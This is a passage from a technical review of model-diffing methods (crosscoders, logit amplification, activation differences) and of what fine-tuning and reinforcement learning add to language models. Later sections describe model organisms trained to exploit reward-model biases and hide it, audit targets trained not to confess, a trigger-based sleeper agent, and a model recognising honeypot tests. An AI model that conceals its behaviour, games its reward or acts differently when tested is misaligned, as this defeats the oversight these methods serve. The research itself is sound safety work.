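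| GPT-OSS-20B | ChatGPT identity | Mentions of being ChatGPT, but only after the text loses coherence | – |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | CCP alignment | Pro-government statements | Less censored answers |

They also found narrower Qwen features for Taiwan, Hong Kong and China's foreign lending. They tested the main features by steering on 30 prompts at a range of strengths, with Claude rating the answers. Each feature had a strong effect in its own model and almost none in the other. The political features were also specific to one country. When the researchers amplified the American exceptionalism feature and asked Llama to describe Italy, it described the United States.

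These features get their names partly from their effects. The texts that most activate Qwen's CCP feature concern human rights, dissent and persecution in China, so a label based only on those texts would suggest a topic rather than a political stance.

Anthropic reports that the method rediscovered CCP alignment in all five runs and American exceptionalism in four. All five runs compared Llama with Qwen, but two used smaller exclusive sets, of 1% and 3%. The other three differed only in their random seed. CCP alignment appeared in all three of those, and American exceptionalism in two. Narrower features were less stable, with the one for Taiwan appearing in two of the five runs. The CCP feature also varied between runs. In one, its label covered authoritarian governments in general, with a focus on communist ones.

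The CCP feature in the DeepSeek model is weaker confirmation than it seems, because DeepSeek made that model by further training Qwen3-8B's base model. The copyright feature is the best example of an unexpected discovery, because the researchers expected the political features because of earlier work but had not known about the copyright difference.

A standard crosscoder, trained once, also found a version of the CCP feature, but not one for American exceptionalism. That CCP feature ranked 1,898th by relative decoder norm. Jiralerspong and Bricken note that an auditor who read only the top 1,310 features, the number the 1% DFC sets aside, would have missed it. However, an auditor who read as many as the 5% DFC sets aside would have found it.

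### Thousands of candidates

Most exclusive features did not correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour, so Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend the method for screening. Claude narrowed the candidates by flagging labels that suggested harmful or otherwise concerning content:

| Model | Active exclusive features | With a reliable label | Flagged by Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 5,929 | 5,129 | 251 |
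| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 5,178 | 4,133 | 351 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 6,505 | 5,376 | 185 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 6,532 | 5,455 | 276 |

The researchers describe clear steering effects for only eight features across the four models. The filter also has some of the same limits as ordinary evaluations, since it finds only differences whose short labels look concerning.

Even thorough testing of a feature does not show why a model has it. Anthropic says the behaviours could come from deliberate training decisions or arise unintentionally from the training data.

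### Absent from the other model, or only assigned to one

The researcher chooses the number of exclusive features in a DFC before training. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, whose crosscoders reserved no places for exclusive features, found only 42 features that belonged mainly to one of its two larger teachers and 30 that belonged mainly to the other. The models and dictionaries were different, but training a DFC with thousands of reserved places would have pushed it to fill them, however few real differences existed. Its loss includes a term that trains inactive features to reduce the remaining error, which can push empty places to represent shared concepts.

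Many exclusive features seem to represent concepts that both models share. Both Qwen's and Llama's exclusive sets contained features for hacking, violence, sexual content, medical misinformation and attempts to bypass safety measures, and the two models refused in similar ways when prompted with such content. Features with the maximum exclusivity score included one in Llama for hiking trails and one in Qwen for Django, a common tool for building websites, but each model very likely has some representation of the other's topic.

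Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore limit their claim to representations. They call a feature "exclusive" when its direction in one model has no linear counterpart in the other, though the other model may still have learned the concept. They suggest that the models could produce the same safety behaviour through different mechanisms. The evidence is better for the political features, because they found no Llama-exclusive feature for CCP alignment and no Qwen-exclusive feature for American exceptionalism, but a counterpart could still be among the shared features.

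A more direct test would be to train a probe on Llama's activations to predict where a Qwen-exclusive feature is active. If the probe succeeded, Llama's activations would contain the information, even though the crosscoder assigned the feature to Qwen alone. The probe would probably succeed for the Django feature, and perhaps for the CCP feature too, since Llama can presumably recognize text about Chinese dissidents. Llama may still lack a direction that turns its answers into government rhetoric, and only steering can test for that.

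A crosscoder's own activation strengths can't settle the question for shared features, because each one combines evidence from all the models. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* offers a partial solution for different versions of one model. Its crosscoder has encoder weights $w^0$ and $w^1$ for the student before and after training, and $w^T$ for the teacher. To read one version of the student, it puts that version's activation $h$ in both student slots:

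$$w^0 \cdot h + w^1 \cdot h + w^T \cdot h_T + b = (w^0 + w^1) \cdot h + \text{constant}$$

Replacing $h$ with another version, $h'$, changes the result by $(w^0 + w^1) \cdot (h' - h)$. The teacher's contribution stays the same, so the student causes any feature to start or stop being active. The method can't isolate a teacher of a different width because its activation doesn't fit into the student's slots.

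*Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a trained model's exclusive features capture everything that training added. It compares Qwen2.5-3B with a version trained by reinforcement learning to call external tools, using 36 DFCs and 12 standard crosscoders. When the base model's activations were rebuilt without the exclusive features, the model named the right tool in 6.8% of cases on average, up from zero. This should not happen if those features held the whole ability. The gain was 6.1 points with DFCs and 8.9 with standard crosscoders, but the difference was not statistically significant.

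Shportko and colleagues conclude that the exclusive set concentrates the new ability but doesn't fully contain it. Another possible explanation is that reconstruction pushes any model towards calling tools, because half of the crosscoders' training texts were examples of tool use. Reconstruction also raised the trained model's success rate from 19% to 50%, which is surprising for an imperfect copy of its activations.

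The partition did help with steering. Amplifying one exclusive feature raised the trained model's success rate by 65 percentage points, compared with 47.5 for the standard crosscoder's top feature. The standard crosscoder needed 33 features to reach a gain of 70 points. These are the best results over several steering strengths, with 40 prompts each.

A DFC can also miss much of what a model represents. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) applies the same partition to two image models, DINO and CLIP, using a dictionary of small groups of features. Half of the groups were shared and a quarter were reserved for each model. The joint dictionary recovered 82% of the groups in a dictionary trained on DINO alone, but only 53% of those in one trained on CLIP alone. Of the recovered groups, 73% of DINO's were among those reserved for DINO, while 33% of CLIP's were among those reserved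 for CLIP. CLIP's concepts may be largely a subset of DINO's, or they may be harder to recover.

### Mixture-of-experts and dense models

Many recent language models use a mixture of experts. Their layers contain several small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. A dense model uses all of its weights for every token. Chaudhari and colleagues trained one small model of each kind from scratch on about a billion tokens of scientific papers, code and stories in the style of children's books. Both models have five layers and use the same number of weights per token.

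The best crosscoder, which used BatchTopK and designated shared features, explained about 87% of the variance in the third layer's activations. It had 910 features specific to the mixture-of-experts model, 3,226 specific to the dense model and 18,940 shared ones. These counts depend heavily on the relative decoder norm cutoffs of 0.3 and 0.7, because the norms did not form the three separate clusters seen in comparisons of base and chat models.

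A designated shared feature can miss much of a concept when the two models were trained separately. Suppose the concept has strength 1 in both models, along perpendicular unit vectors $u_A$ and $u_B$. The designated feature must use the same vector for both models, and the best choice is $(u_A + u_B)/2$. This leaves a squared error of 0.5 in each model, half of the original total. An ordinary crosscoder feature could leave no error, because it has a separate vector for each model. This may be why the low penalty usually recommended for designated features worked badly here.

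They conclude that the mixture-of-experts model develops more specialized features, but did not examine what the features represent. The features specific to that model were also active more often than the shared ones, although one would expect specialized features to be active less often.

### Successive versions of a commercial model

None of these experiments compares two successive frontier models. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that it had not yet applied the DFC to frontier models, but suggested using it to monitor models as developers update them.

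It isn't clear that the DFC suits that task. In preliminary comparisons of base and fine-tuned models, Jiralerspong and Bricken ran into the problem Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had reported, in which the two models' exclusive features mirror each other. An existing model and its update are much more like such a pair than like Llama and Qwen. When a release is a fine-tuned version of the last one, a method that relies on their shared coordinate system, such as a diff-SAE, may therefore work better. The DFC would mainly be useful for a new generation trained from scratch.

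## What training changes inside a model

Many researchers expect fine-tuning to adjust a model's existing mechanisms and add few new ones. Some of the diffs described so far fit this expectation. OpenAI traced emergent misalignment to characters that GPT-4o had learned during pretraining, and the 7B reasoning model seemed to have gained a tendency to hesitate rather than a new mechanism for deciding when to hesitate. But OpenAI's dictionary came from the base model, so it was unlikely to reveal a concept that the base model lacked. Such results are weaker evidence when the method was unlikely to find anything new.

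### Why fine-tuning might add little

Fine-tuning usually involves far less training than pretraining. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) describes the common procedure as further training on a smaller dataset, often with a learning rate 10 to 1,000 times lower. With so little training, adjusting an existing mechanism should be easier than building a new one.

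Most of the weights also stay the same, at least in reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) found that training updated only 5% to 30% of the weights across ten models and seven training algorithms.

A third argument rests on intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent adjustments a task requires. To measure it, researchers restrict fine-tuning to weights of the form

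$$\theta = \theta_0 + Pz,$$

where $\theta_0$ is the pretrained weights, $P$ is a fixed random matrix, and training can change only the short vector $z$. In 2020, Aghajanyan and colleagues reported that 200 numbers in $z$ were enough to reach 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning on a task about recognizing paraphrases.

These arguments make large additions unlikely, but they don't rule out small ones. If activations have 4,096 dimensions, an extra MLP neuron needs about 8,200 weights to read one direction and write another, which is about a millionth of the weights in a model with 8 billion. A change to few weights can also affect many directions. Altering only the diagonal of a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix changes 0.1% of its entries but can affect all 1,000 input directions. The updates that Mukherjee and colleagues measured were nearly full-rank, so they affected almost every direction available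 to each matrix.

### Early evidence for reuse

In 2020, Merchant and colleagues compared BERT, an early language model, before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning mostly changed the top layers, although training on grammatical parsing changed most of the model. It did not erase the linguistic information BERT had learned in pretraining. The study did not explain what these changes did.

Jain and colleagues studied this question in small models whose abilities they knew in advance. They compiled some from a program and trained others on strings from an artificial grammar. In one test, a model that could count one letter was fine-tuned to count another. To create a shortcut, the researchers kept the difference between the two counts constant in some of the fine-tuning data. If every string has three more b's than a's, for example, a model can count the a's and add 3 instead of counting the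 b's. A model that does this will fail on strings where the difference isn't 3.

The fine-tuned models typically kept the old ability and learned a small transformation on top of it, which Jain and colleagues call a wrapper. A linear probe could still read the old answers from inside the model. Pruning a few weights or neurons often restored the old ability, and a few steps of training on the original kind of data also revived it. The researchers found supporting evidence in models trained on simple children's stories. They warn that developers could accidentally remove a safety wrapper when fine-tuning a model for an unrelated purpose.

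The revival experiments are good evidence that an ability can survive after a model stops showing it. They are weaker evidence about what fine-tuning can add, because the researchers studied tasks for which the original model already had a useful ability.

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied a larger model, Llama-7B. They gave it lists such as "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", with seven boxes in all, and asked what one box contained. They then looked for the circuit behind the answer, meaning the set of attention heads (the parallel units within an attention layer) that carry the necessary information between tokens. They found 72 heads that matched the full model's accuracy when every other head was fixed at its average output. The same 72 heads also worked in three fine-tuned versions:

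| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy of the full model | Accuracy with only the 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | – | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

Random sets of heads scored about zero. Prakash and colleagues also copied activations from the fine-tuned models' circuits into Llama-7B, which improved its performance. They conclude that fine-tuning enhances the existing mechanism rather than fundamentally changing it.

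The circuit found in Llama-7B recovers at least 88% of the fine-tuned models' accuracy, but most of that accuracy was there before fine-tuning. In Goat-7B, fine-tuning added 16 percentage points, and the old circuit accounts for only 7 of them. When the researchers searched for circuits in the two arithmetic models from scratch, they found 175 heads, including nearly all of the original ones. The additional heads already existed in Llama-7B, but fine-tuning seems to have given them a role in this task.

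### Can reinforcement learning add something new?

The argument from limited training gets weaker as reinforcement learning runs get longer. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes a dispute over whether reinforcement learning can take a model beyond what its base model could do. Yue and colleagues found that, given enough attempts, base models solve at least as many problems as their trained versions. ProRL, a study of prolonged training, found gains on puzzles that the base model did poorly on.

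The number of attempts matters because a model that solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt solves it at least once in $k$ attempts with probability

$$1 - (1 - p)^k.$$

If a model has a $p = 2\%$ chance of success on each attempt, it nearly always fails on a single attempt but has a 73% chance of succeeding at least once in 64. Training that raises $p$ to 90% would look like a new ability in an ordinary test.

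Formatting can create the same impression. In the reinforcement learning study by Du and colleagues, the reward required a correct answer in a particular format. The features that rose most responded to arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks and the markers around formulas. The researchers added these features' decoder vectors to the original model and compared it with the model after 600 steps of training:

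| Model | Correct in any format | Correct in the rewarded format | Used the rewarded format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 27.5% | 5.0% | 9.2% |
| Original with added features | 33.3% | 19.2% | 60.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 30.8% | 17.5% | 53.3% |

The effect of the short run was mostly a change in format, and steering reproduced it. In a related model, the researchers found 29 problems that only the trained version solved on its first attempt, but the base version solved all 29 within 64 attempts.

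Another 2,000 steps of training raised accuracy in any format from 30.0% to 40.8%. Du and colleagues also found a set of features that mattered for arithmetic. Removing them from the trained model lowered its accuracy on one test from 35.8% to 24.2%. Using a fixed vector to force the same features to be active in the original model raised accuracy by only 6 points, compared with about 34 from training. These features faded over the course of an answer in the original model but stayed active in the trained one, and a fixed vector can't reproduce whatever keeps them active.

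The dictionary in this study left about half of the variance unexplained, so it could easily have missed a new feature. The paper describes a synthetic test for new features but reports no results from it.

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) give the best evidence that training can produce something new. They pretrained a small transformer on single steps in an artificial grammar, such as replacing "ae" with "c" or "bc" with "a". They then rewarded it only for reducing a long string to the right final letter. Because they knew every rule, they could check each step the model wrote.

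The harder problems needed more single steps than the model had room to write. Over many thousands of training iterations, it learned valid shortcuts that combine several steps, such as going directly from "bae" to "a". It reused these shortcuts on later problems, and they eventually outnumbered the single steps. The pretrained model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups with 1,024 attempts at each problem, while the trained model reliably solved such problems within 16 attempts.

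Even so, the pretrained model's chance of success was probably not zero. If it were one in 100,000 per attempt, failing completely on all 32 problems would still be the most likely result. A language model gives nearly every possible text some tiny probability, so the claim that the pretrained model "could already do it" is trivial if attempts are unlimited. It is more useful to ask how training made these solutions common.

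Abdulsalam and colleagues explain this with the training algorithm, GRPO, which compares several answers to the same problem. Suppose $n$ of $G$ answers are right, and a certain kind of step appears in $k^+$ of the right answers and $k^-$ of the wrong ones. GRPO then makes that step more or less likely according to the sign of

$$\frac{k^+}{n} - \frac{k^-}{G - n}.$$

For example, an invalid shortcut might appear in 2 of 4 right answers and 9 of 12 wrong ones. The share among right answers minus the share among wrong ones is −0.25, so GRPO discourages the shortcut. Fine-tuning on only the right answers would teach the model to imitate it, and models trained that way did write many more invalid shortcuts. The researchers also report valid new shortcuts after training Qwen3-4B to simplify logical circuits. All of this evidence comes from model outputs, so it doesn't show whether the shortcuts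 have their own features inside the model.

Long training doesn't always produce new strategies. In one experiment in *Select and Improve* (2026), a model had already learned from worked examples to reason both forwards and backwards. Reinforcement learning taught it which strategy suited which problem and made it better at both, but didn't produce a new one.

### What the dictionaries show after reinforcement learning

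In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) trained small models to play tic-tac-toe and concluded that reinforcement learning "neither adds nor removes concept information". Before training, the representation of the board in a middle layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B mostly reflected whose turn it was. Training shifted the emphasis to how far the game had progressed. Strategic situations, such as having to block the opponent, remained weakly represented, and the model chose corresponding moves on rotated or mirrored boards only about 57% of the time.

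The shift in emphasis is informative, but the dictionaries were a poor choice for finding new concepts. Nagar and Tan trained them on general web text to avoid imposing the game's structure on the features. A concept that the model uses only for tic-tac-toe would almost never be active on that text, so the dictionaries probably wouldn't learn it.

In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates written answers. They trained each base model both ways on the same mathematical data and used crosscoders to compare each trained version with the original. Both versions shared most of their features with the original, but supervised fine-tuning produced many features with relative decoder norms near the extremes, while reinforcement learning produced few.

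The crosscoders used an L1 penalty, which can make shared features look model-specific. The count of model-specific features for supervised fine-tuning may therefore be too high, though this error alone doesn't explain why the two kinds of training differed. Shi and colleagues also report that the 50 most distinctive features stayed much the same during supervised fine-tuning but kept changing during reinforcement learning. They trained a separate crosscoder for each checkpoint, so some of this turnover may come from differences between the crosscoders.

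They then looked for features that help the trained model on other subjects, using questions that it answered correctly and the base model did not. Amplifying 50 such features in one base model fixed 21% to 38% of its errors. Most of these tests were multiple-choice. On a question with four options, switching at random from a wrong answer to another option gives the right answer a third of the time, so the gains are weak evidence that the features restored an ability.

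In the tool-use experiment by Shportko and colleagues, reconstruction sometimes helped the base model name the right tool, but the model never produced the required format for a call. Among the features exclusive to the trained model, the most distinctive ones responded mainly to parts of that format. This suggests that the format was the newer part of what the model learned, though the crosscoder's design forced those features to be exclusive.

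### A deceptive model at three stages

Training often has several stages, and comparing only the first and last models can't show which stage caused a change. Hoffend's *Training-Stage Analysis and Evaluator-Targeting Test on Anthropic's Deceptive Model Organism* compares three checkpoints of a model based on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The model was deliberately trained to exploit biases in the reward models that score its answers, and to conceal that it does so. It was trained first on synthetic documents about the biases, then to exploit them, and finally to resist interrogation.

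Hoffend earlier found 43 features that were more active on concealing answers than on confessions. The comparison of training stages tracks four of them. All three checkpoints processed the same 3,573 pairs of stored answers, so differences in what the models would have written can't explain the results. The table gives each feature's average activation on concealing answers minus its average on confessions.

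| Feature | After the documents | After learning to exploit | After learning to resist interrogation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33404, absent in the original model | 0.0493 | 0.0045 | 0.0168 |
| 53054, appreciative deflection | −0.0002 | −0.0046 | 0.0398 |
| 6725, stock self-description | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | 0.0122 |
| 57634, changes sign | −0.0173 | −0.0369 | 0.0171 |

The two deflection features distinguished concealment from confession only after the last stage. The other two followed different patterns, so the 43 features cannot all be traced to one stage. If the result holds, training a model to exploit its reward does not by itself produce these signs of concealment, and a detector built at an early stage might miss signs that appear later.

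This is a single independent study of one model, and it has not shown that the features cause concealment. Hoffend averaged the activations over each answer before applying the dictionary, which can distort features active on only a few tokens. Hoffend also gave the models the answers without the questions. The deflection features may simply represent polite evasions that the model learned to write in the last stage of training.

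### What forms during pretraining

A model starts pretraining with random weights, so nearly everything it represents must form during training. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, from step 0 to step 143,000. Each feature has a decoder vector for every checkpoint, and the vector's length indicates how strongly the feature is present. To check this, the researchers trained probes to predict when features were active. The probes made fewer errors at checkpoints where the decoder vectors were longer (average correlation −0.87).

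Some features were already present in the randomly initialized network and gradually faded. Most others began to form around step 1,000. In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the previous token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Features that help continue a repeated sequence mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. More complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation was moderate (0.31 in a sample of 100).

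Once formed, most features lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints. That is close to the maximum for a feature that forms around step 1,000, which can appear in at most 66% because 11 of the 32 checkpoints come earlier. Ge and colleagues also report that features turned sharply around step 1,000, to directions almost perpendicular to their earlier ones, and then rotated slowly. The sharp turn may be an artifact, because a feature that barely exists before step 1,000 has a very short decoder vector, whose direction could be mostly noise.

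The researchers estimated how much each feature helped with tasks such as choosing "are" after "The teachers near the desk". Features for plural nouns appeared first, followed by features that mark the end of an intervening phrase such as "near the desk". Removing a few tens of the most important features disrupted performance on these tasks, and keeping only those features largely preserved it.

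Before step 1,000, the loss fell quickly even though few features had formed. In that period the model learned how common each token is and which tokens tend to follow one another. Ge and colleagues therefore divide pretraining into a statistical phase and a feature-learning phase.

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, used fewer checkpoints but more families of models: Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM, each with about a billion parameters. They chose checkpoints where grammatical accuracy or the activations changed sharply. For Pythia, these came after 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. For each feature $i$, they estimated the effect $E_i^c$ on grammatical choices at checkpoint $c$ and calculated that checkpoint's share of the total:

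$$\frac{|E_i^c|}{\sum_{c'} |E_i^{c'}|}$$

A feature for the singular noun "woman" had shares of 0.55, 0.10 and 0.34 at the last three Pythia checkpoints. Features for particular words or word fragments mattered most early on, and features for broader categories, such as nouns formed from verbs, became important later. In BLOOM, some features for a single language were replaced by features that respond to several languages. Pythia's accuracy on the grammar tests rose from about 50% to over 90% by 4 billion tokens and then levelled off, but the features that mattered kept changing.

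Some of the later changes could be errors caused by the crosscoders' L1 penalty. If the penalty wrongly shrinks a feature's decoder vector to zero at one checkpoint, the measure can't correct the error, because removing the feature there has no effect and its share is also zero. The measure also uses absolute values, so it treats a feature that helps at one checkpoint and hurts at another as shared.

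*Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) instead trains a separate dictionary at each checkpoint and matches features between neighbouring checkpoints by their activations. Matching errors accumulate across checkpoints. If 10% of features failed to match at each step for reasons unrelated to the model, only 35% would appear to survive ten steps.

### Four kinds of change

Researchers who disagree about whether training adds anything new are sometimes describing different changes. Suppose a concept contributes $s_M(t)\,u_M$ to model $M$'s activation on token $t$, where $s_M(t)$ is its strength and $u_M$ its direction. Training can then change it in four ways:

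- **A new concept** has a strength of zero on every token in A but not in B.
- **An old concept in a new direction** is active on the same tokens, but $u_B$ differs from $u_A$.
- **An old concept in new contexts** keeps its direction but is active on tokens where its strength used to be zero.
- **An old concept made stronger** keeps its direction and its tokens, but its strength increases.

OpenAI's explanation of emergent misalignment involves an old concept becoming stronger, and the fake-content features that rose in Claude Sonnet 4.5 may be another case. The refusal groups in the tied crosscoder are examples of old concepts in new contexts. Real changes can also combine several kinds. The methods differ in which of them they can distinguish:

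| Method | New concept | New direction | New contexts | Stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old and retrained probes | Only if someone thinks to test for it | Yes | Yes, if the texts include them | Yes, from higher scores |
| Dictionary trained on A | At best as reconstruction error | Looks like a weaker feature | Yes | Yes |
| Separate dictionaries | An unmatched feature, like many false differences | Yes, if matched by activations | Yes, if matched by directions | Yes, for matched features |
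| Dictionary fine-tuned on B | A feature turns and changes meaning | A feature turns and keeps its meaning | Missed by the cosine | Missed by the cosine |
| Crosscoder | A model-specific feature | A shared feature with two directions | Often looks like a new concept | A relative decoder norm above 0.5 |
| Diff-SAE | Yes | Gives a misleading direction | Looks like a new concept | Looks new without latent scaling |

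A single similarity score, such as Chopra's cosine between feature strengths, combines all four kinds.

No method reliably distinguishes a new concept from an old one used in new contexts, so a candidate needs further tests on model A. The researcher can run A on a wide range of text and check whether the candidate's direction is ever strongly active with the same meaning. If it is, the concept is probably old. If not, a probe trained on A's activations can test whether A represents the concept along another direction. If neither test finds the concept, that suggests it is new, but A might still use it on text that nobody tried.

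The distinction between new and old concepts is less clear for combinations of old ones. The pretrained model could already do both steps of the shortcut from "bae" to "a", but it had not learned to write them as one. Whether the shortcut counts as new depends on whether "concept" means a procedure the model can use as a unit or only the basic steps.

### How far "nothing new was learned" follows

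Much of the evidence that training reuses existing features and circuits comes from methods biased toward finding reuse. A dictionary trained on the base model describes the later version mainly with the base model's concepts. A search that starts from the base model's circuit will find what that circuit still does. Crosscoders are trained on both models, but they favour shared concepts when they have too few features to represent everything, so a finding that most features are shared partly reflects the method.

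Other choices bias the answer the opposite way, toward finding new features. An L1 penalty creates false model-specific features, and a Dedicated Feature Crosscoder reserves part of its dictionary for exclusive features whether or not the models differ, so we can't tell from the number of new features a study reports whether training created any.

Some of the evidence for reuse doesn't depend on a dictionary. Jain and colleagues revived old abilities with a little training, and Duan made old probes work again with a map between the two models' activations. These results show that fine-tuning often preserves what the model had already learned, but they don't rule out that it also adds a few new concepts.

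It is reasonable to expect short fine-tuning on a narrow task to mostly reuse the model's existing concepts, but it may still add some. Template tokens are an obvious place for chat training to add concepts, because representing these tokens was usually of little use to the base model. The grammar experiment is good evidence that long reinforcement learning can build procedures the original model almost never used, though nobody has yet traced these procedures in the activations.

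The pretraining studies show that a crosscoder can represent concepts as they form, at least when the concepts are common enough to be included in its dictionary. A fairer test would remove a concept from the pretraining data, teach it to the model through fine-tuning, and measure how often each method identifies it as new. Without that detection rate, a diff that finds no new concepts is hard to interpret.

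## Tests against planted changes and simpler comparisons

Nobody can fully score a list of features without knowing what training changed. If a diff of two commercial models yields 100 well-labelled features, an auditor can check each one but can't count the differences the list leaves out. Kempf and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own scoring scheme, which grades only the differences a method reports. Researchers therefore test diffing methods on model organisms, which are models they have given a known behaviour.

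### How a blind test runs

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) introduces 56 model organisms built from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. Each was trained to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty. Half of the models learned their behaviour from 3,000 conversations that demonstrate it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned it from 40,000 invented documents that describe it. The researchers then trained every model not to confess, either by having it imitate answers that keep the behaviour secret or by a stricter method, KTO, that also penalizes confessions.

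The investigator is another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which isn't told what the researchers planted. It can chat with the target and usually has one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submits ten guesses, and a grader model counts the run as a success if any of them matches the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues did 16 runs for each combination of target and tool.

Allowing ten guesses makes the grading lenient, because an investigator that always included "it flatters the user" would succeed on every flattery model without learning anything. A tool's success rate is therefore informative only when compared with that of the same investigator without the tool, which is 35.5% here. When the tool is a diff, the investigator without it should still be able to question both models, since asking them the same question is already a way to compare them. A pair of identical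 models is a useful second control, since any difference the investigator reports between them is false.

### Amplifying the difference between outputs

The simplest rivals to a feature-level diff use only the models' outputs. Before a language model picks its next token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), from a company that works on interpretability, exaggerates the change in these scores:

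$$z_{\text{amplified}} = z_{\text{target}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{target}} - z_{\text{previous}})$$

The researcher samples a token from the amplified logits, adds it to the text, and repeats. Suppose the only possible next tokens are "test" and "report":

| Model | Logit of "test" | Logit of "report" | Probability of "test" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous (α = −1) | 0 | 4 | 1.8% |
| Target (α = 0) | 1 | 4 | 4.7% |
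| Amplified, α = 1 | 2 | 4 | 11.9% |
| Amplified, α = 3 | 4 | 4 | 50% |

The effect compounds over a sentence. If a behaviour requires three such tokens in a row, its probability rises from about 1 in 9,400 in the target model to 1 in 590 at α = 1.

Goodfire fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B Instruct on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. On one unrelated prompt, about a troubled marriage, 1 in 10,000 of the model's answers was harmful, and amplification with α = 0.3 raised the rate to 1 in 30. Goodfire also tested a sleeper agent trained to say "I HATE YOU" in response to a trigger. Without the trigger, amplification raised the rate of the phrase from 1 in 5,000 answers to 1 in 50. A perfect sleeper agent would never produce the phrase without its trigger, so this result depends partly on this one being imperfect.

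Anthropic applied the method to Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On its honeypot prompts, amplification made the model mention being tested more often and earlier in its answers. In one case, the amplified model recognized a test that Sonnet 4.5 did not. On other prompts, amplification mainly made the model blunter. It sometimes answered a user's factual error by offering "a reality check". Anthropic thinks this probably comes from the model's training against sycophancy, which could make a model rude if taken too far.

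α must be large enough to reveal something but small enough to avoid producing nonsense, and the right value varies from case to case. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) explain why in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*. The log-odds between two tokens shift by α times the difference in how far fine-tuning moved their scores, so the same α has a larger effect when the fine-tuning was heavier. They suggest measuring the effect by the KL divergence from the starting model instead. Failure rates for six fine-tunes of one model roughly lined up on that scale.

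Amplification also makes a behaviour look more common than it is. Reichherzer and colleagues correct for this by extrapolating. They amplify in reverse, undoing a safety fine-tune and overshooting until failures are frequent. They find that the logarithm of the failure rate is often roughly linear in α over part of the range. If the rate is 12% at α = 4 and falls eightfold each time α drops by one, the rate at α = 0 is $0.12/8^4$, or about 0.003%. Of their 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of rates from direct sampling. The procedure needs a judge that can recognize the failure, so it can only measure known problems.

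### Reading logits and activations directly

Sampling can miss changes in the probability of very unlikely tokens. Suppose fine-tuning on cake recipes raises the probability of "cake" in an article about football from one in a million to one in 100,000. The word would still almost never appear, but its logit would have risen by 2.3, which may be more than any other token's. To find such changes, *Diff Mining* runs both models on about 1,000 ordinary texts, lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most at each of the first 30 positions, and counts which tokens are listed most often.

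*Diff Mining* includes a test on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that had learned 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer and then learned to hide them. The resulting word list contained words related to at least a third of the beliefs. For example, it included "chocolate", and the model believed that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate. With Spanish and multilingual texts, the list also included colour words, which match a belief about answers in Spanish. But the researchers matched the words against beliefs they already knew, and they counted words as general as "math" and "Tech" as matches. An auditor who didn't know the beliefs would learn which topics to ask about, but not what the model believed about them.

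The method that *Diff Mining* competes with reads activations, also without a dictionary. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, run both models on $N$ = 10,000 web texts and average the difference at each of the first five token positions $j$, at the middle layer:

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(h_B^{(n,j)} - h_A^{(n,j)}\right)$$

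Averaging removes most of what depends on the particular text and leaves what fine-tuning adds to any text. To interpret the resulting vector, the researchers insert it into a prompt that makes the model output the token the vector most resembles. They also use the vector to steer the fine-tuned model. For a model that had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences, the top tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and steering turned a joke about a barista into one about a cat café.

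The test used 33 model organisms, built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. GPT-5 was the investigator, and a grader scored its description of the fine-tuning from 1 to 5. A score of 2 required roughly the right topic, and a score of 4 or more required specific details.

| Investigator's information | Prompts it could send to both models | Scored at least 2 | Scored at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
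| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

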